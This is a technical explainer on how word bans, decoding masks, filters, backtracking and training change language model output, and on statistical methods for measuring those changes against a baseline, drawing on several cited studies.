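# How language models change their output under constraints, and how to measure the change

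## Constraints, sampling and markers

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The people who build and use such models often limit what the models may write. For example, a magazine's house style may exclude a word, or a company may screen answers before customers read them. Any such rule is a constraint, whether it is in the prompt (the text the model receives), acts during generation, applies to finished text or comes from training. A constraint can change what a model writes, and the change may extend well beyond the forbidden item. Measuring the change takes some care, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary even when nothing has changed.

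### Why one prompt yields many texts

Language models process text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Variants of a common word often have separate tokens. For example, "however", "However" and each of these with a leading space can be four different tokens. Rarer words are split into several tokens. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to suppress overused phrases, gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may assemble from "cat" and "atonic".

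At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text it has already written. Course slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) describe generation as a loop of two steps, computing the next-token probabilities and drawing one token from them. This draw is called sampling. Suppose that after "The plan is cheap." a model gives "However" a probability of 0.5, "But" 0.3 and "It" 0.2 (these numbers are invented, as are later ones introduced with "suppose"). About half of all runs will continue with "However". Each later step depends on the tokens already written, so a difference in one early draw can lead to two answers with different content.

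A setting called temperature controls how evenly the draw spreads. If s(w) is the model's raw score for token w and T is the temperature, then

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the probabilities above hold at T = 1, then lowering T to 0.5 lifts "However" to about 0.66, and raising T to 2 drops it to about 0.42. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, warn of trouble at both ends, with repetitive text from very peaked distributions and incoherent text from very flat ones. Many systems also cut off the improbable tail. Nucleus sampling, for instance, draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up a chosen share, such as 90%. University of Washington lecture slides illustrate the choice with the opening "The city of Paris is": taking the top token every time yields "the capital of France", drawing from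 the full distribution yields "accordion Tuesday gravel", and nucleus sampling yields "known for its stunning architecture".

The same prompt often produces different texts even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to the way servers group requests. Computers round when they add numbers of very different size, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ gives 0 or 0.1 depending on which pair is added first. The number of other requests on the server, which the user can't control, changes how the server splits up its sums. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, ran 250 prompts in different groupings and found that the resulting shifts in next-token probabilities were mostly small, with a median of 0.003 and a maximum of 0.18. When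 two tokens are nearly tied, even a tiny shift can change which one the model picks.

So the thing to study is the whole range of texts a model could produce for a prompt under fixed settings, together with their probabilities. This is the output distribution. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, write the probability of a text y with L tokens as a product of its next-token probabilities:

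p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_L | y₁ … y_{L−1}, x),

where x is the prompt. Nobody can list the whole distribution. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, who had models play the word game Taboo in Italian, used one model with a vocabulary of 262,145 tokens; ten-token texts from that vocabulary number about 10⁵⁴. Researchers therefore draw a sample of outputs and let it stand for the rest.

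Rauba and colleagues object to the common practice of comparing one answer from before a prompt change with one from after, because each answer is a single draw and chance alone could explain any difference. They first measure sampling variation, which is how much repeated answers differ from one another at baseline (the same model on the same prompts without the constraint). A constraint has a visible effect only if constrained answers differ from baseline answers by more than this variation.

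### One ban in four places

A ban on the word "however" can enter a system at four points, and it does something different to the output distribution at each.

The simplest constraint is a prompt restriction, which is a sentence in the prompt. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, appended a sentence to 40 questions forbidding "however", "therefore", "moreover", "furthermore" and "additionally". The sentence changes only the context from which the model computes its probabilities, so it can change the answer from the first token. Every token remains available, so the model can still use a forbidden word. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, avoided all five words in 98.3% of 120 answers, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct did so in 91.7%.

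A decoding mask instead acts during generation, setting the probability of forbidden tokens to zero at every step. In the invented example, the mask removes "However" and the software rescales the remaining two probabilities, so "But" rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and "It" from 0.2 to 0.4. The prompt doesn't mention the ban, so the model computes exactly the same probabilities as in the baseline until the mask first removes a token.

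Masks are awkward because they forbid tokens, while people want to forbid words. A mask on "however" alone still allows "However". If the tokenizer splits "HOWEVER" into "HOW" and "EVER", blocking "HOW" also blocks every other word that starts with that token. In an extreme case from Candussio and colleagues, the forbidden phrase on a Taboo card was the Italian "per la miseria". Their mask covered any token that shared a beginning with "per" or "la", so it removed 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles.

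They therefore also tried backtracking, as did Paech and colleagues. The software lets the model write until a complete forbidden word appears, returns to the word's first token, suppresses or weakens that token there, and samples again. This avoids blocking allowed words but slows generation. Paech and colleagues measured a 69% to 96% loss in throughput, depending on the length of the list of forbidden words.

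A filter is a separate check on text that the model has already produced. It might search each finished answer for "however" and then block the answer, cut the word or send the answer back for another attempt. The filter does not change the model's own output distribution, at least on a fresh attempt with the same prompt, but it does change the distribution of text that reaches the reader. The change depends on what the filter does when it finds the word. Cutting the word leaves a sentence without its connective. Discarding the answer and sampling again until one passes removes answers with "however" from the collection without leaving a trace in any single text.

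Finally, developers can train the model to avoid banned patterns. Paech and colleagues find each point where the model began a banned pattern and train it to prefer several plausible alternatives there. If "however" were banned, for example, the training would make "but" or "yet" more likely in its place. After training, this requires no instruction or extra software when the model generates text.

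The same list of bans can have very different side effects depending on how it is enforced. Paech and colleagues tested a list of 8,000 overused patterns on Google's Gemma-3-12b and found that masking the patterns' tokens lowered writing quality to 28 out of 100, with misspellings and incoherent passages. Backtracking removed every listed pattern without loss of quality. Training removed 83% to 92% across lists of 2,000 to 8,000 patterns and kept quality within 1% of the original. Another language model graded the writing, so the small differences in quality are less reliable than the large drop under masking.

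OpenAI has used both training changes and a prompt instruction to reduce an unwanted habit in its models. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the models came to mention goblins and other creatures in their metaphors after a training reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality had favoured such language. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the model's developer prompt in Codex, a coding tool. Users of the tool do not write this prompt.

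### What counts as a marker

A marker is a measurable feature of the output whose distribution differs with and without the constraint. Finding one requires comparing collections of text produced under each condition. A single answer without "however" doesn't show that the word was banned, since many unconstrained answers also lack it. The distributions can differ even if their averages are the same. For example, answers might keep the same mean length under a constraint but vary much less in length.

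Rana's work on banned words shows how easily a plausible marker can fail this test. He suspected that a model breaks a ban when it attends more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" (attention is the internal weighting by which a model draws on earlier tokens). That pattern appeared in 90% of the prompts where the model broke the ban, but also in 93% of those where it complied. Rana compared failures with successes, not constrained text with free text, but in both comparisons a feature's frequency in one group means little without its frequency in the other.

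Useful markers fall into five families.

*Word choice* is the most direct marker. To measure the effect of a ban on "however", one would count that word and its likely substitutes, "but", "yet" and "nevertheless". OpenAI did a similar count when it found that "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1. The baseline must use the same prompts and settings, as this case also shows. Responses in the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. A change in how many users chose that personality would therefore have changed the overall count even if the model had stayed the same.

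*Phrasing and punctuation* covers multi-word patterns and punctuation marks. Paech and colleagues divided a pattern's frequency in model output by its frequency in human writing and found that some models use "It's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as people do. Dividing a pattern's frequency in constrained output by its frequency in unconstrained output would show whether banning one connective also reduces the use of commas or contrasting clauses.

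*Content and length* markers concern what an answer covers. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had a language model split each baseline answer into separate factual claims and check which ones also appeared in the constrained answer. With "however" and the four other connectives banned, Llama's answers kept 64% of their length and 62% of their claims, while Qwen's kept 29% of their length and 41% of their claims. These figures are averages over only eight questions. Such losses have attracted attention because a model can avoid five connectives without dropping a third of its answer.

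*Position in the text* is the point where constrained and unconstrained answers begin to differ. A ban on "however" might leave an answer unchanged until its first contrast, or it might change the opening line. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that the answers diverge within the first one to three tokens in the instruction-tuned models they examined.

*Token probabilities* are available only to someone who can read the model's numbers as well as its text. Rana computes the probability that the model's answer to, say, "The capital of France is" begins with "Paris", once without a ban (P₀) and once with it (P₁). Since a word has several spellings in the vocabulary, he adds them up:

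P₀ = Σ P(v) · P(end | v),

where v runs over the variants (lower case, capitalised and so on, with and without a leading space) and the second factor is the probability that the word stops there, so that "Parisian" does not count. P₀ − P₁ is then the amount by which the ban suppressed the word. This marker can register a change that sampled text would miss: if P₀ is 0.9 and P₁ is 0.6, the likeliest answer is "Paris" both times.

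### Why compliance is not enough

The compliance rate alone doesn't show how much a constraint changed the output, because an output may obey a rule by chance. Suppose that 60% of a model's essays and 2% of its recipes contain "however" when nothing forbids it, and that 2% of each do when the prompt bans the word. Compliance is 98% for both, but the ban prevented nearly all the expected violations in essays and had no apparent effect on recipes.

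Measuring a constraint's effect requires the baseline violation rate b, the share of unconstrained outputs that contain what the constraint would forbid. If v is the violation rate under the constraint, the effect is b − v, or (b − v)/b as a fraction of the baseline. Neither can be calculated from v alone. For example, Llama complied with the ban on connectives in 98.3% of its answers, but without b it is unknown how many of those answers would have avoided the five words anyway. The baseline also varies a great deal between tasks. In the Taboo experiments, which forbid the most obvious words for the task, only 24.7% to 34.0% of descriptions complied when the prompt contained no ban.

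Measuring b first helps a researcher decide how many outputs to collect and which prompts to use. At a baseline rate of 2%, a batch of 100 unconstrained outputs has about a 13% chance of containing no violations, so a clean batch under the ban would be weak evidence that the ban works. A researcher who knows this in advance can collect more outputs or pick prompts on which the word is common. The same counting rule must also apply with and without the ban. Rana counts whole words regardless of capitals, whereas Candussio and colleagues also count any word with the same stem, and this stricter rule will raise both b and v.

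Even a correct figure for b − v covers only the forbidden item. Accounts of constrained writing differ on what happens to the rest of the answer.

### Four views of the change

The simplest view is that the model drops only what the rule forbids and the permitted answers keep their relative probabilities, an ideal known as exact conditioning. Another view is that a ban in the prompt competes with the forbidden word's original probability, so the model breaks the ban more often when the word was more probable to begin with. A third is that even a minor constraint can make the model give a different kind of answer, much shorter and less detailed, which researchers call response collapse. Sceptics attribute much of the measured change to other causes, such as a longer prompt or a required format, and ask for a matched control, which is a comparison prompt with the same length or information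 but without the constraint being tested.

These views can each be right about some constraints and some models, so the disagreement is largely about how much each explains. They differ on whether the change exceeds sampling variation, which is estimated by comparing the baseline with itself. They also differ on where the change appears. If the model merely drops a word, the text before the first likely "however" should look much like the baseline, but if it switches to another kind of answer, the change should be visible almost at once. A third disagreement is whether a reader who has only the output could infer an undisclosed constraint. Exact conditioning would leave little evidence except the word's absence. A collapse would leave a great deal, but if the sceptics are right, a longer prompt or a new format could leave much the same traces without a ban.

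## The view that the model only drops what is forbidden

Exact conditioning is the most precisely stated of the four views. It comes from researchers who build decoding software and use it as a standard for judging that software. They do not claim that a model behaves this way when prompted to avoid a word. But the standard gives definite predictions for any constraint, so it is a useful reference for measuring the other views. Some of these predictions are surprising, such as that a ban on commas should make answers much shorter.

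### Permitted texts keep their relative probabilities

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, a study of code generation, write the standard as

P(s | c) ∝ P(s) · c(s),

where s is a complete text, P(s) is its probability without the constraint, and c(s) is 1 if the constraint permits s and 0 if it doesn't. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". One sets the forbidden texts to zero and divides the others by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. Every permitted text therefore rises by the same factor, and for any two permitted texts s and s′,

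P(s | c) / P(s′ | c) = P(s) / P(s′).

Suppose a model has four possible answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first contains "however". Banning the word should raise the probabilities of the other three to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. The second answer is still 1.5 times as probable as the third.

The case for this standard is that the model's probabilities reflect how well each text fits the prompt, while the constraint adds only that some texts are not allowed, which is no reason to favour one permitted text over another. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) also gives a practical reason. Software testers look for bugs by feeding a program many varied inputs, and a generator that keeps producing a few odd ones will exercise less of the program. In one-hour tests of the database engine SQLite, inputs generated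 with a decoding mask reached 28.26% of the program's branches, while inputs from the best of the paper's three samplers, which move towards exact conditioning, reached 33.70%. However, among those three samplers, the ones closer to exact conditioning reached slightly fewer branches, so the standard was a good but imperfect guide in this test.

The simplest way to achieve exact conditioning is rejection sampling. The model generates text without being given the rule, and a filter discards each output that breaks the rule and resamples until one passes. The text that reaches the reader therefore follows the model's original distribution, conditioned on satisfying the rule.

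The drawback is that the software may need many attempts, averaging 1/r if a share r of unconstrained outputs is permitted. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for SQLite test scripts in a strict format, and only 2 of 500 outputs complied, or one usable script per 250 attempts. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that long texts make this worse. If each token has a chance p of breaking the rule, a text of d tokens passes with a probability of about (1 − p)^d. At p = 0.01 and 500 tokens, about one text in 150 would pass.

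Rejection sampling can help researchers even where it is too slow for a product. If they discard the outputs that violate the restriction from a baseline batch, the rest are a sample of what exact conditioning would produce. If outputs written with the restriction in the prompt differ from that sample by more than sampling variation, the restriction has done more than remove forbidden texts.

### How a mask changes the odds

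A decoding mask avoids the wasted attempts, but it checks each token only against the text so far. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the consequence with an example adapted from earlier work. A model writes five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of 1/32. Under the constraint, if the first digit is 0, every later digit must also be 0. This permits 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Under exact conditioning, each of these 17 strings should have a probability of 1/17, or about 6%.

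At the first digit, the mask allows both 0 and 1, because a permitted string can start with either. Each keeps its probability of 1/2. If the model draws 0, the mask removes 1 at all four remaining steps, so the string 00000 has a probability of 1/2. If the model draws 1, the mask never removes anything, and each of the 16 strings that start with 1 has a probability of 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32. The unconstrained model is equally likely to write 00000 and 10000, but the masked model is 16 times as likely to write 00000 as 10000.

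The same effect appears in a general formula. At each step i, the mask removes some tokens and the software divides the remaining probabilities by their total, zᵢ. The masked probability of a text with n tokens is then

P(s) / (z₁ · z₂ · … · zₙ).

The totals for 00000 are 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, and their product is 1/16, so the string's probability rises from 1/32 to 1/2. The probability of a string that starts with 1 doesn't change, because every total is 1. Exact conditioning divides the probability of every permitted text by the same number, whereas a mask divides each text's probability by the product of its own totals. The texts that gain most are those in which the model was likely to write something forbidden and the mask forced a different choice.

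Li and colleagues gave a model the start of a function that computes the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. The model assigned a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, a command that no longer exists in this version. It assigned 19.21% to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which computes something else. Exact conditioning would keep the correct replacement 96 times as probable as `matrix_power`. But with a mask, `matrix_power` rose to 57.70% and the correct replacement stayed near 20%.

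The problem arises because the two names start the same way. Some valid commands start with "matrix", so the mask allows that token, and the model picks it 60.46% of the time. After "matrix_", the model puts 99.59% of its probability on "rank", which the mask removes. The remaining 0.41% is then scaled up to 100%, and most of it goes to "power". Melcer and colleagues note that masking raises the probability of such a continuation no matter how improbable it was. If a rule forbids AA and the only other option after A is B, a masked model that has written A must write B, even if B had a probability of 0.0001 at that point.

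Masks do not always distort this badly. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that the distortion at each step depends on how much the permitted tokens differ in their chances of leading to a permitted text. In their example, the only permitted outputs are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40%. After "a" it stops, as the rule requires, in 10% of cases, and after "b" it completes "ba" in only 1%. With a mask, 40% of outputs start with "b". Under exact conditioning, only 6.25% would, because the model's probability of producing "ba" is 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, while its probability of producing "a" is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. If both openings were equally likely to lead to a permitted output, the mask's split of 60% and 40% would be correct.

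Melcer and colleagues measured how much the effect varies by simulating a model that writes three letters, choosing A, B or C with equal probability each time. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities and is zero when the distributions match. With no ban, 10,000 samples gave a divergence of 0.0014, which is sampling variation. Masking only AAA raised it to 0.0075. Masking every string that starts with A except AAC raised it to 0.3836, because a third of all outputs became AAC.

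Banning a common word that is a single token should usually resemble the milder case, since most permitted tokens leave similar chances of a later violation. Long phrases and strict formats are riskier because the model can generate several tokens of a forbidden text before the mask acts.

### Weighting each token by what can follow

The remedy is to take the rest of the text into account. For a text so far x and a candidate token w, exact conditioning requires

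P(w | x, c) ∝ P(w | x) · h(xw),

where h(xw) is the chance that the model, writing freely after xw, would end with a permitted text. Alpay and Senturk identify this as a Doob h-transform, a standard tool in probability theory for conditioning a random process on a later event. In the binary example, h is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 after an opening 0 and 1 after an opening 1. Multiplying by the original 1/2 gives 1/32 and 1/2, which rescale to 1/17 and 16/17. After that first digit, no further correction is necessary.

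Exact conditioning can therefore change words long before the forbidden one would appear. In the earlier example with "However", "But" and "It", a mask on "However" leaves "But" at 0.6 and "It" at 0.4. Suppose that the model later writes "however" in 10% of texts that open with "But" and in 50% of those that open with "It", as in "It is, however, slow". Exact conditioning multiplies the baseline probabilities, 0.3 and 0.2, by the chances of avoiding the word, 0.9 and 0.5, and rescales the results to 0.73 for "But" and 0.27 for "It". If both openings led to "however" equally often, the ratio between them would stay at the baseline. An early change therefore fits this view only if it favours openings that are less likely to lead to a violation.

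Nobody can compute h for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible continuation, so researchers have tried several ways of estimating it. One earlier method, ASAp, starts by assuming that every opening can lead to a valid text, then subtracts the probability of each failure it meets. It eventually reaches exact conditioning, but Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that after 100 samples on the SQLite task it was still further from exact conditioning than a plain mask was.

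Li and colleagues use similar bookkeeping but let the software revise earlier tokens in the same text. In the PyTorch case, once the software finds that "rank" is invalid, the correct probability of "matrix" drops from 60.46% to 0.55%. The software therefore keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%. Otherwise, it goes back and picks a different token. This method took about 20% more model calls than masking in one set of tests and 60% more in another.

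Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead start from a complete masked text, cut it at some point and let the model rewrite the rest under the mask. The software then accepts or rejects the new version by comparing the model's original probabilities for the two texts, adjusting for how likely the masked model is to produce each. The unknown total over all permitted texts cancels out of this comparison. After ten rounds on standard problems, the KL divergence was 2.1 to 5.1 times lower than with a mask alone. The best variant rewrote the whole text each time.

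A fourth approach learns h in advance. Özgü and colleagues collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and record which are valid. They train a small model to predict validity from the next token and the parser's record of the text's position in the grammar. Averaged over their grammars, this gave a KL divergence four to five times lower than masking did, with at most 1.25 times the running time.

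These corrections can greatly improve accuracy. Li and colleagues tested 419 commands that a newer version of the library TensorFlow keeps only under a longer name. The model DeepSeek Coder 6.7B gave the correct new name on its first attempt in 10.98% of cases with a mask and 50.60% with their correction. On 1,000 real code files, the score of Qwen2.5 Coder 7B rose from 35.60% to 49.30%. Gains on general programming problems were much smaller, for example from 64.15% to 69.18% for the same model on the benchmark HumanEval. The TensorFlow tasks suit the method because the old and new names often compete from the first token, as in the PyTorch case. They also have a single right answer, unlike most prose, so these results are weak evidence about whether exact conditioning produces better essays.

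### A ban on a common mark favours short answers

Exact conditioning also removes a larger share of long texts than of short ones, because a long text has more chances to contain a forbidden item. The formula (1 − p)^d from Melcer and colleagues gives the size of the effect, although the application to punctuation here is not their result. Suppose each token has a 4% chance of being a comma, independently of the others. A text of 50 tokens then has no commas with a probability of 0.96⁵⁰, about 0.13, and a text of 300 tokens with a probability of 0.96³⁰⁰, about 0.000005. The table compares these probabilities with those for a mark that occurs once in 1,000 tokens.

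| Frequency of the forbidden mark | 50-token text has none | 300-token text has none | Advantage of the short text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 100 tokens | 0.13 | 0.000005 | about 27,000 times |
| 1 in 1,000 tokens | 0.95 | 0.74 | about 1.3 times |

If half of a model's unconstrained answers have 50 tokens and half have 300, exact conditioning on the absence of commas would leave a set in which about one answer in 27,000 is long. Conditioning on the absence of the rare mark would raise the share of short answers only from 50% to 56%.

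A mask does not have this effect, because it removes the comma at each step and raises the probabilities of all other tokens by the same factor, which makes the model only slightly more likely to stop. Suppose that a model stops with a probability of 1/300 at every step, so its average answer is 300 tokens long, and again writes a comma 4% of the time. With a mask against commas, the average falls to 288 tokens. With exact conditioning, it falls to 23, because only answers without commas remain, and those are mostly short. Length can therefore help distinguish the two mechanisms if the forbidden item is common.

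The assumption of independence exaggerates the effect, because commas cluster and some kinds of answer, such as bulleted lists, may have none. If 1% of the model's 300-token answers were lists without commas, the short text's advantage would drop from 27,000 times to about 13 times, and nearly all the permitted long answers would be lists. So exact conditioning can change an answer's format as well as its length, even though the relative probabilities of the permitted texts stay the same.

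This complicates any experiment that bans commas, as Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did. A shorter answer under such a ban is not by itself evidence against exact conditioning, but a much shorter answer under a ban on a rare word would be, because that ban should hardly affect length. Comparing constrained answers with baseline answers that already obey the ban would settle whether the model conditions exactly, but this is practical only for rare items. Under the independence assumption, a researcher would need about 200,000 baseline answers of 300 tokens to find one without a comma. For the mark that occurs once in 1,000 tokens, three out of four baseline answers would obey the ban.

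The arithmetic also shows that exact conditioning is not always what people want. Someone who forbids commas probably wants the same answer with different punctuation. Exact conditioning preserves the relative probabilities of the comma-free texts, but those texts may cover much less than the usual answer.

### Banning a model's favourite phrases

The constraints in the work on code and grammars forbid invalid text, but Paech and colleagues forbid valid text that a model overuses. In 2,000 stories and similar pieces, Gemma-3-12b used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as human writers. Bans on such patterns are difficult because they remove what the model is most likely to write.

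Their backtracking method comes closer to exact conditioning than a token ban does, but it still gives different probabilities. Suppose a model, at some point in a story, writes "silent" half of the time, "catatonic" a quarter and "catlike" a quarter, and the two longer words both start with the token "cat". Only "catatonic" is forbidden. Exact conditioning would give "silent" 2/3 and "catlike" 1/3. A ban on the token "cat" leaves only "silent". A mask that waits until after "cat" and then removes "atonic" gives each remaining word 1/2, the same distortion as in the PyTorch case. Backtracking returns to the start of the word in the quarter of runs that produce "catatonic" and then avoids "cat", so "silent" gets 3/4 and "catlike" 1/4. The method that Li and colleagues propose would give the correct 2/3 and 1/3.

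Paech and colleagues can also weaken the ban. When a forbidden pattern appears, the software multiplies the probability of its first token by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1. It then resamples from the tokens that are still reasonably probable compared with the most probable one. In their example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. At s = 0.2, "Tapestry" drops to 0.0099, but "Mural" is still less than a tenth as probable, so the software allows the forbidden word. At s = 0.4, the method suppressed about 90% of the listed patterns in ordinary stories and still let the model use a phrase when prompted to.

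At full strength, backtracking preserved writing quality even with 8,000 patterns, while token bans were already unusable with 2,000.

The researchers also compared their own training method, which they call final token preference optimization (FTPO), with a standard one, direct preference optimization (DPO). FTPO raises several alternatives at once and penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens, whereas DPO raises one alternative at a time and controls other changes less closely. The results for Gemma-3-12b were:

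| Training and list size | Listed patterns removed | Writing quality (out of 100) | Variety of vocabulary (untrained model = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101.1 |
| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 90.2% | 67.3 | 97.7 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95.1 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91.0 |
| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 80.6% | 58.2 | 81.9 |
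| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81.4% | 54.6 | 73.9 |

FTPO and DPO trained on the same pairs of tokens, so the loss of variety under DPO comes from the training method, not the ban. Results also vary between models. FTPO removed only 66% of a list of 1,000 patterns from Llama-3.3-70B, which the researchers had to train more cautiously. They did not measure how far these outputs were from exact conditioning. Even if a model writes well after a ban, it may choose among the permitted texts in different proportions than before.

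### Markers of each mechanism

Rejection sampling can be detected only in a collection of texts, because the unconstrained model could have written any single text that passes. In such a collection, the forbidden word is missing, answers are shorter if the word was common, and topics that call for the word are rarer. Rejection sampling does not create substitutes. If a filter discards every answer with "however", the remaining answers use "but" as often as baseline answers that lack "however". A higher rate of "but" would suggest a mechanism that replaces the word within the text.

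Masks can visibly damage the text. Melcer and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to complete five tasks without using a particular vowel, and repeated this for each of the five vowels. When a mask blocked the vowel, the model wrote "unches" for "inches" and "brn" for "brain", and in places used Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. Four AI researchers, who did not know which method produced each text, gave the masked outputs an average of 3.56 out of 5 for quality, against 4.68 for unmasked ones. The prompt stated the ban in both conditions, and the model without a mask broke it every time, so the difference comes from the mask. There were only 25 outputs per method, and banning a vowel is extreme, but the misspellings match what Paech and colleagues saw with long lists of banned tokens. A less visible sign of masking is that allowed words are missing because they share a first token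 with a forbidden one, which is a risk with the broad masks in the Taboo game.

A reader with access to the model's probabilities could also look for tokens that were very improbable where they appear, such as "power" after "matrix_". Rejection sampling would produce such tokens no more often, relative to other permitted text, than the baseline does.

With backtracking, the marker depends on how far the software goes back. Paech and colleagues return to the start of the forbidden phrase, so the text before it is what the model would have written anyway, and a different phrase follows. Melcer and colleagues return to a randomly chosen earlier point, most often a recent one where the model had several plausible options. In the vowel test, their method scored 4.52 for quality, and the outputs mostly avoided the letter by using other words. ASAp starts the text over after each failure. It used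 so many attempts that it often ran out of its allowance after a few words, and one of its answers on the history of artificial intelligence was just "History of Intelligence".

Training changes the model's probabilities throughout the text rather than at a fixed point. After FTPO, the forbidden phrases became rare in Gemma's output but did not disappear. After DPO with the longest list, the clearest sign of training was a loss of about a quarter of the measured variety in the model's vocabulary, an effect that extended beyond the listed phrases.

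## The view that the forbidden word competes with the instruction

On the competition view, a ban in the prompt lowers the forbidden word's probability while the rest of the prompt raises it, and the result depends on which effect is larger. For example, a question about the capital of France makes "Paris" nearly certain, so a ban on "Paris" must counteract a much stronger effect than a ban on "Lyon". The view therefore predicts violations, mainly on prompts that strongly favour the forbidden word, whereas exact conditioning would produce none. If the pull towards the word persists when the model complies, the model may write a related form, a paraphrase or other words of the same kind.

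### Semantic pressure

Rana ran the most direct test. He uses "semantic pressure" to mean P₀, the probability of the forbidden word when it isn't banned. He assembled 2,500 prompts with one expected answer each, divided equally among idioms ("Spill the ___"), facts, everyday knowledge, creative completions and surreal sentences. Every prompt asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a single word, and the constrained version also told it not to use the expected word. He sampled 16 answers per prompt at temperature 1, for a total of 40,000.

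The model broke the ban more often when pressure was higher. In the revised version of the paper, the violation rate rises from 5% at the lowest pressures to 44% at the highest. Rana summarises the rise with a logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

p(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ · P₀))).

The first version, from January 2026, estimated β₀ as −2.40 and β₁ as 2.27. At a pressure of 0.1, β₀ + β₁ · P₀ is −2.17 and the curve gives 10%. At 0.9, the sum is −0.36 and the curve gives 41%. The revised curve gives about 6% and 39% at the same pressures.

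The January version describes the relationship as "remarkably tight", but its own figures are less regular than that:

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Observed violation rate | Curve at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,193 | 9.1% | 10.2% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 162 | 20.1% | 15.2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 103 | 20.4% | 22.0% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 126 | 20.8% | 30.8% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 916 | 46.3% | 41.2% |

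The violation rate hardly changes between 0.2 and 0.8, and only 391 of the 2,500 prompts fall in that range. The data therefore show a clear difference between words the model rarely chooses and words it nearly always chooses, but are much weaker evidence for the shape of the curve in between.

It is also easy to misread the rise itself. For a one-word answer, semantic pressure is simply the baseline violation rate b. Without a ban, a prompt with a pressure of 0.9 would yield the word in about 90% of answers. On the revised curve the ban cuts this to 39%, which removes 57% of the violations. At a pressure of 0.1 it cuts 10% to 6%, which removes 40%. So the ban was, if anything, proportionally more effective on the words that the model favoured most. A ban that halved every word's probability would produce violation rates of 5% and 45% at these two pressures, close to the range that Rana observed.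 (The comparison is approximate, because he sampled only from the most probable tokens that make up 90% of the total.)

The results support the competition view's claims that a ban works only partly and that the word's original probability still affects its probability under the ban. They do not show that the ban itself weakens as the pressure towards a word rises. Showing that would require the fraction (b − v)/b to fall with rising pressure.

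### What happens inside the model

In the January version of Rana's paper, suppression (P₀ − P₁) averaged 22.8 percentage points where the model complied and 5.2 points where it broke the ban. The two groups started from very different pressures. The word's probability fell from 0.30 to 0.08 where the model complied and from 0.71 to 0.66 where it didn't.

Comparing only prompts of equal pressure would remove that difference, but part of the gap would remain because of how failure is defined. Suppose 20 prompts all have a pressure of 0.9, and the ban lowers the word's probability to 0.8 in ten of them and to 0.2 in the other ten. If the model answers each prompt once, the first ten should produce about eight failures and the other ten about two. Average suppression is then 0.22 among the failures and 0.58 among the successes. Failure is more likely when P₁ is high, and at equal pressure a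 high P₁ means low suppression. The gap confirms that the ban's effect varies from prompt to prompt, but it doesn't explain why.

Rana used a technique called the logit lens to find where in the model successes and failures separate. Qwen has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and each updates an internal representation of the text. The logit lens takes the representation from an earlier layer and applies the model's final step, which converts it into token probabilities. This gives a rough estimate of what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. The forbidden word's probability stayed near zero through layer 20, with or without the ban. In the revised version, successes and failures diverged in layers 22 to 27.

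The January version went further and named layers 23 to 27 as the cause of violations. As evidence, Rana ran 769 high-pressure prompts with and without the ban, then swapped the representation at one layer of each constrained run for the one from the baseline run. Swaps at layers 24 to 27 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.03 to 0.07. However, a swap at the last layer gives the constrained run the baseline's finished representation, so its output must move towards the baseline whatever caused the violation, even if the ban had acted only in the early layers.

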